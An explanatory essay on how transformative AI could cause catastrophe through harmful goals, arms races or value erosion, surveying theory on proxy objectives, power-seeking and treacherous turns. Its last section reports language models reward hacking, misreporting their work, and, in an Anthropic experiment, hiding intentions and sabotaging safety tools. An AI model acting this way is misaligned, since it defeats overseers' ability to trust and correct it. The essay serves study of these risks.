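# Three Ways Transformative AI Could Go Wrong: Harmful Goals, Arms Races and the Erosion of Human Values

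## What are the three mechanisms, and who first told them apart?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. People who study its dangers repeatedly describe three mechanisms, among others, that could lead to catastrophe. First, an AI may pursue goals that turn out to be harmful. Second, rival companies or states may race each other, or strike first, even if their AI does exactly what they tell it to do. Third, competition may slowly eliminate things people care about, because those who give them up do better than those who keep them. These mechanisms often occur together, but the main reason to distinguish them is that they call for different remedies.

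### The basic terms

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was about to make the subject a priority. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version. An AI counts if it could do, without human help, everything that scientists do to develop a technology that causes such a transition. It also counts if, at about the cost of hiring people, it could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016, or the work that earns more than half of the world's wages. Finally, an AI counts if it is itself the technology that causes the transition, as a very advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be.

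AI could be transformative without resembling a human mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system could fall well short of both and still be transformative, for instance by speeding up one important branch of science. "Transformative AI" is a usefully broad term because neither an arms race nor an erosion of values depends on anyone building a superintelligence.

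In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) writes that readers tend to take the definition too lightly because it reminds them of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences, which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than any produced by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The exact threshold is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that even an AI able to outperform people in many jobs would not obviously cause change on that scale.

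An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, calls it "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found only one author who limited the term to extinction. Other authors also count a permanent collapse of civilisation, or suffering on an astronomical scale. Philosophers also disagree about the precise definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define it as a loss of potential or of expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). The dispute matters most for value erosion because, unlike an asteroid strike, a slow loss of what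 people value may never reach a point at which anyone could say that the catastrophe had happened.

A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being the catastrophe itself. For example, a breakdown of trust between great powers weakens the response to many dangers at once. The EA Forum entry *Existential risk factor* takes the concept from Ord. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) hypothesizes that some already documented effects of AI act as risk factors by magnifying other sources of existential risk.

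A risk mechanism is the causal process that leads to a catastrophe, as distinct from the outcome or the story someone tells about it. Nuclear war, for example, is an outcome that could happen because an AI with a badly chosen goal launched missiles, or because a government feared losing its arsenal and fired first. Different measures might prevent the war in each case, even though the same people would die.

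### Three examples and a test

Goal-specification failure is harm that arises because the goals people gave an AI, or the goals it learned in training, are not what people want. Vold and Harris cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans, and it develops a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The harm occurs without any malfunction or malice, because the instruction left out something that everyone took for granted.

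Arms races and first strikes can cause harm even when every AI does what its owner wants. Suppose two hostile states both have AI that is very good at breaking into computer networks. Each would be content to leave the other alone, but each fears that the other will get in first, so both order their AI to break in. In the next crisis, each finds the other's software in its power grid and takes it for the start of an attack.

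Value erosion can come from competition, without a faulty goal or a crisis. Competition can produce results that no competitor wants, because behaviour that survives well tends to spread. *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes this argument and adds that AI may intensify such competition. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* describes the end point as a humanity that is essentially powerless although it never explicitly lost control. For example, a shipping firm might keep people in charge of its decisions because its owners think such work is worth having. If its rivals hand their decisions to AI and undercut it, the firm has to follow or close. If the same thing happens in every industry, people end up with little say in the economy, even if most owners would have preferred otherwise.

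These cases differ in whose behaviour, or what condition, would have to change to avert the harm. In the ocean case, the AI's goals would have to change. A machine whose goal included breathable air would not have caused the disaster, whatever its maker's competitors were doing. In the case of the two hostile states, the incentives between the rivals would have to change, perhaps through defences good enough to make waiting safe, or an agreement that each side can check. Better goals for the AI systems would not help, because they did only what their owners asked. More restraint from one government would not help much either, because its rival would still have reason to break in.

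The shipping firm could try an agreement too, but a newcomer that never signed it could undercut every firm that had. What has to change is the selection pressure on all of them, meaning the tendency of firms that sacrifice the valued thing to grow at the expense of those that keep it. The distinction between this case and that of the two states is not perfectly sharp, since both involve competition. But a race or a crisis usually involves a few identifiable rivals and an identifiable decision, while value erosion happens through a very large number of small decisions, most of them sensible for the people who make them.

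Sometimes the test identifies two mechanisms. If a laboratory rushes an AI with a faulty goal into use because a competitor is close behind, a better goal would have prevented the harm, and a weaker competitor might have too. The harm had two causes, and because the test classifies causes rather than events, one disaster can involve more than one mechanism.

### Agency and structure

The test extends an idea from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided the risks of AI into misuse, where people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in an often long causal chain. Both lead analysts to pick out one agent whose different conduct would have prevented the harm. In cases of misuse, they want to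 change a malicious person's motives, incentives or access to the technology, and in accidents they want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer.

Social scientists call this a focus on agency, and they contrast it with structure, the environment and incentives within which agents act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same if any single agent behaved differently. They compare such a situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. Its rigid timetables may still have helped to widen the First World War, though historians disagree about this.

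To find structural risks, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking different questions about a new technology. Does it make defensive and offensive moves hard to tell apart? Does it create trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance? Does it make a competition look winner-take-all? Existing structures also affect how people build AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash that at first looked like a technical accident, but they trace it partly to commercial and career pressure on the engineers.

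Remedies such as ethical guidelines and punishment work on individuals, whereas a structural risk requires many actors to change course together, through law, norms or treaties. That is hard within one country and harder between countries, because they have no common authority. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not think it hopeless, and cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as cases where states managed it, at least for a while.

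They give examples of their starting assumption but don't measure how often it holds, and there are plausible exceptions. Vold and Harris, drawing on Bostrom, note that a developer with a long lead could add safety measures even if they slowed its system down. In that case one agent's choice would matter a great deal. Whether a danger is structural therefore depends partly on how many competitors there are and how close they are to each other, and both can change.

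Arms races and value erosion are both structural risks on this account, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not distinguish between them. They group the weakening of nuclear deterrence with the loss of privacy and the displacement of workers, because in each case AI could do harm without an accident or obvious misuse.

### From one argument to several

Worries about machines taking over are much older than the field. Vold and Harris trace them from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to Alan Turing in 1951. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener stated the goal problem in nearly its modern form. He wrote that if we cannot easily interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good raised a different possibility, which he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed people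 at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the two ideas into one argument. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three features of that argument: a focus on alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers or users intend), an assumption that AI will arrive through a sudden jump in one system's capability, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely.

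The sudden jump supports that argument in three ways. First, it lets one AI gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. If progress were gradual, other systems nearly as capable would stand in its way. Second, it leaves no moderately powerful systems whose failures could show people what to fix. Third, it allows a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough to win. If progress were gradual, we would expect weaker AIs to attempt some deception and get caught, which would serve as a warning. An AI with harmful goals is still possible without the jump, but Bostrom's reasons for thinking catastrophe likely are much weaker.

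Sceptics challenged the idea of a sudden jump in capability. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel described a standard disaster story in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else in existence, receives a simple goal, and pursues it single-handedly with terrible results. He saw no clear reason to expect such jumps. He also observed that machine learning tends to proceed in the opposite order, with developers first specifying a goal or a source of feedback and the system then growing more capable under its direction. He did not regard his doubts as decisive, and still thought the area well worth working in.

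The argument can survive in a weaker form, which Vold and Harris reconstruct with four premises. First, people could build an AI with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligence (they use the phrase more loosely than Bostrom does). Second, people may be unable to control it. Third, its intelligence does not determine its goals. Fourth, systems with very different goals are likely to converge on some of the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, that conflict with human interests. The conclusion is only that people could build an AI that threatens their existence, and Vold and Harris call the probability very low. They also report that later writers no longer rely on an intelligence explosion. An AI does not need a drive to improve itself if people have incentives to keep improving it, and even a fairly narrow system could be dangerous if it controlled something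 critical enough, such as military decisions.

Adamczewski found that the recently prominent arguments departed from Bostrom's in two directions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Katja Grace of AI Impacts dropped Bostrom's assumption of a jump in AI capabilities but kept the focus on alignment. In their picture, many AIs with somewhat wrong goals spread gradually through the economy, and human values fade from prominence as these systems make more of the decisions. The important gap is then between AI and people, rather than between the leading AI and the next best. An obvious objection is that people would notice and correct the trouble early, while the systems were still weak. One reply is that people may notice a fault without knowing how to repair it, or may keep using a faulty system because it is useful enough.

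Other writers dropped goal failure and warned instead that people might misuse AI, that it might make war between great powers more likely, or that competition might erode human values. None of these dangers depends on a sudden jump. Adamczewski was not especially impressed by these arguments. Most were shorter and less detailed than Bostrom's, and the harms they described were rarely existential in scale. It was also unclear why some of the arguments should apply to AI more than to any other important technology.

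People changed which arguments they relied on most, but they did not invent the later ones to replace the argument about a sudden jump. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of an AI race in 2013, a year before *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom had written about competition weeding out what people value as early as 2004. These dates are evidence against the simplest version of what Garfinkel called "justification drift". He had warned that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons keep changing, it may be reasoning backwards from a conclusion it likes. Individual researchers may still have drifted, and Adamczewski asked them to say which argument actually moves them.

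### Where the three-way division comes from

Vold and Harris also give three reasons for concern, which are the control problem, an AI arms race and the weaponisation of AI. They match these to accident, structural risk and misuse. The control problem corresponds to goal-specification failure. Their section on arms races fits the second mechanism well, since it covers cutting corners on safety, conflict between competitors and the weakening of nuclear deterrence. Their third reason concerns malicious actors and autonomous weapons rather than value erosion. They give the control problem most of their attention because it is peculiar to AI, whereas arms races and weapons raise problems already familiar from nuclear weapons.

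A year earlier, in 2020, Allan Dafoe had drawn a different distinction, between three pictures of what advanced AI will be like. From the superintelligence perspective, the main challenge is an AI agent vastly more capable than any human. From the AI ecology perspective, advanced AI is a worldwide population of systems, some like agents and others more like services or companies, with no single system dominant. From the third perspective, AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which can upset military balances, labour markets and politics through mundane applications. Dafoe thought the three were compatible, and that a superintelligence would be sufficient but not necessary for existential risk.

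The perspectives correspond only loosely to the mechanisms. Goal failure looks most urgent to someone who expects a superintelligence, and value erosion is easiest to imagine in an ecology of many competing systems. But Dafoe also discusses racing developers under the superintelligence perspective, because a race makes it harder to build such a system safely. The perspectives bear more directly on where to look for solutions. If the chief danger is a single runaway system, it makes sense to concentrate on the few laboratories likely to build it, whereas a danger spread over many systems and institutions requires work that is spread out too and draws on many more kinds of expertise.

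The division into harmful goals, races and value erosion is drawn from across this literature, not from any one author. The closest to a single source is *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda that lists four sources of catastrophic risk: robust totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman AI not fully aligned with human values, and "systematic value erosion from competition". Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey in a footnote for suggesting the clear statement of the risks. All four risks except totalitarianism correspond to the mechanisms described here, though the boundaries differ. Dafoe treats the AI race as making misalignment more likely and lists war separately. The three-way division groups races with first strikes because changing the incentives between rivals could relieve both.

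## Why is it hard to give a powerful AI goals that do no harm?

People care about many things, and anyone who sets a goal for a machine can describe or measure only some of them. The omissions may not matter much if the machine is weak. A very capable machine will find ways to score higher on its goal that its designers never considered, and some of those ways will use up things that people value but left out of the goal. King Midas made this mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and starved because his food did too.

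Developers train or direct an AI with a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel imagines a cleaning robot whose reward depends only on how little dust is left in the house. The robot throws out valuable objects because they are dusty, and rips open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside. Its designers could add a rule about which objects to throw away, but they would find it very hard to write code that separates rubbish from everything else.

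*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the difficulty of specifying an AI's goals to that of writing a complete contract. Contracts leave things out because the parties make mistakes, some terms would be unenforceable, or thinking through every contingency would take too much effort. Courts and custom fill many of these gaps between people, but an AI that pursues only its stated reward has nothing comparable to fill the gaps in its goals.

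### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this reasoning into a mathematical result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. The person is always better off with more of any attribute, but every attribute uses up limited resources. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world in whatever way raises the proxy, getting as close as it can to the highest score that resources allow.

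If the robot's changes eventually settle down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. To see why, suppose the robot stopped while an omitted attribute was still above its minimum. It could still raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so it would not have stopped there.

A small example shows how this can look like success at first. Suppose someone divides a budget of 10 between two goods, a and b, and the true value of the division is √a + √b, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only a. They start with 2 units of a and 8 of b.

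| Counted good (a) | Uncounted good (b) | True value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) raises the true value, because a was scarce and b was plentiful. Anyone who checked the results during this move would see the proxy and the true value rising together, and might conclude that the proxy was good. At (8, 2), the true value is back to where it started. Moving the last unit, from (9, 1) to (10, 0), lowers the true value by 0.84, more than three times the gain from the first three units.

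The loss in this example is limited, because b cannot fall below zero and having none of it is merely worth nothing. If the true value were log a + log b, it would fall without limit as b approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when such unlimited losses are unavoidable. The condition is, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. If that holds, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, then maximising any fixed proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. If the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy avoids unlimited loss. The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough that the value of a little more of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

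Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely difficult, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried rewarding every pair of attributes, and each pair eventually left the designers worse off than when they started.

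The theorem makes the quite strong assumption that the robot can always get more of a counted attribute by giving up an omitted one. Real goods often support each other. If varied recommendations also bring in advertising revenue, for example, maximising revenue would tend to preserve some variety. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops and that nobody changes its goal, and it does not specify how long the good stretch lasts.

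It also concerns omissions, which can do far more harm than slightly wrong weights. Suppose the proxy in the example were √a + 0.8√b, which undervalues b by a fifth. Full optimisation would stop at about (6.1, 3.9), for a true value of 4.44, barely below the best possible. A proxy of a + 0.8b gives b the same weight, but optimising it leads back to (10, 0) because it ignores diminishing returns. Designers therefore need a complete list of what people value and a roughly correct account of how the value of each item changes as people get more of it.

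Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two remedies. The first is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that a rise in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard because designers would have to protect many things that they cannot list. The second is to keep revising the proxy so that it covers what currently matters most. In the example, the person would reward the robot for *a* until it reached (5, 5) and then switch it off. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources. If it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, it is safe only if the person switches it off at once, which produces nothing. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and it must not interfere when the person tries to change its goal.

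### When the system learns a different goal

Even a perfect objective might not be enough, because a system can learn to pursue something other than what its developers reward. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish reward misspecification, where the designers reward the wrong thing, from goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. As an example of misspecification, they cite a system meant to win a boat race in a video game. Its designers rewarded it for points, so it steered in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race.

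In one example of misgeneralisation, a system learned to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters. Shields protected it from the monsters, so it learned to gather shields as well. When the researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept gathering shields, although it no longer needed them. The reward was not at fault. During training, a system that valued shields for protection would have behaved the same way and earned the same reward as one that valued shields for their own sake, so the training favoured neither.

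*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two more cases. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system learned to harvest trees where they were abundant by chopping as fast as possible, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest.

The two failures can be told apart by their scores, because the boat's circling scored highly on the designers' own measure and collecting useless shields did not. A better reward would have fixed the boat, but the shield collector needed either training in worlds without monsters or some way for its designers to see what goal it had learned.

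By analogy with evolution, some researchers expect a more troubling form of misgeneralisation in advanced systems. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people use birth control and sacrifice their lives for causes. They ended up wanting food, sex and many other things that used to go along with reproduction. Garfinkel, in the interview with Lempel and colleagues, suggested that this happened partly because our ancestors' brains could not represent anything as abstract as passing on genes, and partly because simple rules of thumb take less effort to follow than a calculation from first principles. He was unsure how far either reason carries over to machine learning. If a system goes wrong because it can't yet represent the intended goal, more training on more varied situations might fix the problem.

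Thorstad is more sceptical. He accepts that goals will sometimes misgeneralise, but notes that many of the known examples come from very simple systems and that none comes close to a failure that would threaten humanity. He expects the problem to shrink as developers train systems on a wider range of material. That is plausible for ordinary situations, but less reassuring for the one that matters most, when an AI could actually take control, because developers cannot safely give it that opportunity during training.

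### Why many different goals would make power useful

Revising an AI's goal works only if the AI allows it, and it might not. An AI that is switched off can't achieve its goal, and an AI given a new goal will stop working towards the old one. Almost any goal therefore gives an AI some reason to keep running and to keep that goal. Money, information and computing power are also useful for almost any goal. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals, meaning that agents with very different ends would want them as means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many of them, and perhaps all, are forms of power.

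Thorstad distinguishes three claims about AI and power. The first is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would in fact pursue it. The third is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it does not follow from the other two. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others.

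An AI that sought power would still have to gain it. AI Impacts points out in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that power takes many forms, and that greater competence may not outweigh all the others. Bales and colleagues reply that an AI need not rely on superior ability. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems could become very numerous and act together. People might also hand over power voluntarily because the systems are useful. For example, an army might let AI control its drones.

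### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, work with a standard model of decision-making in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

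Here, s is the agent's current state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer influence it. The average runs over many possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite.

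Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and receives that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3, so it has more power.

The central argument relies on counting reward functions. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent could reach by staying on produces a reward function that makes staying on the best choice. Each reward function that favours shutdown has a partner of this kind, so at least half of the possible rearrangements of the rewards favour staying on. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

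The more alternatives to shutdown an agent has, the larger the majority of reward functions that favour avoiding it. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) describes a toy world with four states where an agent can remain indefinitely, only one of which is shutdown. It shows that at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown there. The paper suggests that in a larger world, such as the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

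Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only agents that act perfectly in a finite world, whereas real systems make mistakes and see only part of their surroundings. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to behaviour that systems learn. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that act perfectly would gather resources at everyone else's expense. They also acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random, though it may still be hard to pick one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

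Thorstad builds his main criticism on that last point. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. A person with those two values swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. By the same reasoning, we can learn little about an AI by counting possible reward functions unless its training could easily have produced any of them.

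He also illustrates how fragile the counting can be by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where an agent can do nothing except, say, count sheep, and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so the counting argument implies that most agents would choose to enter it. If they really would, the danger has an easy solution. But if a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the argument about shutdown is much weaker.

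Tarsney uses a different argument and finds more support for the claim that agents tend to seek power. He assumes that an agent chooses whatever has the best expected result according to its own preferences, and that we know nothing about those preferences. On his definitions, an agent has more power when it can bring about a larger range of outcomes or of probabilities of outcomes. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen preferences is at least as likely to pick a more powerful position as a less powerful one, and on some of his definitions strictly more likely.

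He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in this way. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1 in 4, leaving the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that dreads a single outcome and is happy with the rest will take the first option. An agent that cares only about a single favourite will take the second, since the first would give that favourite only a 1 in 9 chance. Which option offers more power in the relevant sense therefore depends on the agent's preferences.

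This difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps satisfy almost any preference. Tarsney's result is therefore most informative about an AI far stronger than everything around it. It is much less predictive in a world with many powerful actors, where grabbing power is risky and takes a lot of resources. The earlier dispute about sudden jumps in capability matters here because a jump is one way a single system could get that far ahead.

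An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so obliging that any one of them could have chosen the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Conflict begins when the parties want different things and will not defer to each other. The theorems alone cannot show that an AI would be in conflict with people, because that depends on its goals.

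### Would training produce such goals?

Garfinkel made a similar point to Thorstad's about technology in general. Most possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but we shouldn't expect open windows in flight, because engineers don't choose designs at random. He argued that the same is true of AI, and that developers aiming for a helpful system would have to miss by a long way to produce one that kills people for their atoms.

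This is a good reply to anyone who treats an AI's goals as randomly chosen. It is weaker against the two failures described above, because training selects for behaviour that scores well in the situations developers have tried. Training will usually remove a fault that lowers the score, but a fault that raises it, or doesn't affect it until circumstances change, can survive. Bales and colleagues suggest that both sides should spend less time on all possible goals and more on the ones that real training is likely to produce.

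Many of the classic examples also depend on a machine that takes its instructions literally, and language models generally do not. In an example from Russell that Thorstad quotes, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this sole aim, and asked whether it would infect people. It refused and explained that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Garfinkel had argued in 2020 that a system should learn the common-sense reading of requests if people train it on sensible responses or reward it when they are happy with the result.

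*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) also suggests that AI systems may learn human values as well as they learn what human faces look like. Nobody has to write down the rules for a face, and, as *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* summarises the comparison, the systems do not leave out the nose. But making a typical face is different from searching for the image that a face-recognising program rates highest. A hard search will find any errors in the program, and the top-rated image may not look like a face at all. Similarly, a learned model of human values could be accurate about ordinary actions and still go wrong when a powerful system searches for the action that the model rates highest.

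Knowing what people want is also different from acting on it. A con artist understands his victims well and uses that understanding against them. Bostrom calls the general idea, that intelligence does not determine goals, the orthogonality thesis. On this view, GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model knows why infecting people would be wrong, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do over a long task, with real opportunities and a strong reward for results. A system with harmful goals would have good reason to give the same reassuring answer.

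The objection still has some force after this reply. Machines now seem much less likely than they once did to cause harm by misunderstanding what their makers meant. Developers also train a language model's knowledge and behaviour together, so a good understanding of people may well make good behaviour easier to teach. Müller and Cannon, whom Bales and colleagues discuss, go further, arguing that a truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise the unethical ones. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

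### Would people catch the problem in time?

Besides the early warnings that gradual progress would bring, Garfinkel sees a second safeguard: developers shape a system's goals and abilities together. Nobody would want a cleaning robot that tears up the furniture, so its designers have no product to sell until they can convey what "clean" means. He sees no reason for this to change as systems become more general. If slow progress on goals holds back useful systems, it is misleading to picture a deadline by which someone must discover how to control a finished superintelligence.

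He also described the best reply, which is that progress might lead to what he called an "unhappy valley", where methods for conveying goals are good enough to make a system useful but not safe. The danger is greatest where results are hard to judge. Anyone can see that a robot has torn up a sofa, but an AI that plans cities might produce designs that look excellent and have serious faults that only emerge decades later. The system would be good enough to sell, so commercial pressure to improve its goals would fade just when the remaining errors had become hard to see.

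A treacherous turn would make the valley wider, because the AI would hide its goals until people could no longer correct it. The usual reply is that gradual progress would expose clumsy attempts at deception first. Garfinkel defended this reply by comparing AI systems to children, who lie often and get caught often. But it assumes that people would respond to a warning by fixing the cause, when they might only train the system until the visible signs disappeared. Garfinkel also accepted that someone who wanted to cause destruction might deliberately finish a system that any normal developer would abandon.

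AI Impacts also doubts the argument about competent agents with the wrong goals, because it seems to apply to companies too, and they have not destroyed humanity. A company pursues profit, an incomplete proxy for what society wants, and has far more resources than any individual. One possible answer, suggested by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, is that governments keep revising the terms on which companies make money, through taxes, regulation and lawsuits, and companies usually move slowly enough for this to work. Companies also consist of people, who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. It is unclear how well these checks would work on AI systems that acted faster than regulators could and did not depend on human staff.

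### Does an AI need to have goals at all?

All of these arguments assume that advanced AI will pursue goals across a range of situations. A system that only answers questions or translates documents may have no use for power. Bales and colleagues report that the engineer Eric Drexler argues it is possible and desirable to build advanced AI without the dangerous kind of goals.

One theoretical argument against Drexler is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, so sufficiently advanced systems will behave as if they maximised some consistent measure of value. Bales and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have separately criticised this argument. The link between avoiding such losses and maximising a single measure is weaker than simple versions of the argument assume. Tarsney, whose own theorems assume agents that maximise such a measure,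 is also sceptical of the argument.

The economic argument is more convincing. A system that can take an objective, make a plan and carry it out is worth more than one that waits for instructions at every step. Grace lists this among the reasons to expect goal-directed systems, along with the possibility that training will produce them without anyone intending it. Tarsney describes how developers turn a language model into such a system. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and software carries it out and returns the results so that the model can adjust the plan.

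However, customers also pay for systems that are reliable and easy to correct. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that this demand may favour less independent systems if many AI systems develop gradually in a competitive economy. An assistant that finishes a task and then stops has a goal in some sense, but that goal gives it little reason to resist being switched off. How much more independence developers give their systems depends on what buyers want and what rivals offer, as well as on what is safe.

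## What do present AI systems show about goals going wrong?

The boat that circled for points and the system that hoarded shields were small programs in simple games. Since 2025, researchers have found related failures in language models that write software, use the internet and work for hours without supervision. Some of the evidence comes from controlled experiments, and some from incidents in which models under test attacked real companies and people. Developers have made several of these failures rarer, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would hold outside tests.

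### Cheating on the score

Developers train the strongest models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. That text, called the chain of thought, is one of the few ways to see why a model did something.

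Automatic tests often determine a model's score on coding tasks, as a proxy for whether the software works. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. A model might write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which measure how well models can break into computer systems, though this does not mean that every model cheated or that any cheated often.

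Cheating doesn't always involve a plan to deceive. When a model misreports its own work, its reasoning often shows no such plan, just a note that it will now summarise what it has done. Across many models, those that cheat more on long tasks also tend to invent plausible answers more often when asked impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. These models may have a general tendency to produce whatever looks like success, though their developers' priorities could explain both behaviours.

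A bigger worry is that learning to cheat on one kind of task might change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper from November 2025. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents that described ways of cheating on certain coding tasks. After this, it cheated less than 1% of the time and was not significantly more misaligned than before. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that had been used to train an earlier product, Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing tasks on which the tricks would work.

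The effects went beyond coding. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to. One plausible explanation is that people's writing links cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding a model for cheating also strengthens the rest. If so, the experiment involved both reward misspecification in the coding tests and misgeneralisation beyond them.

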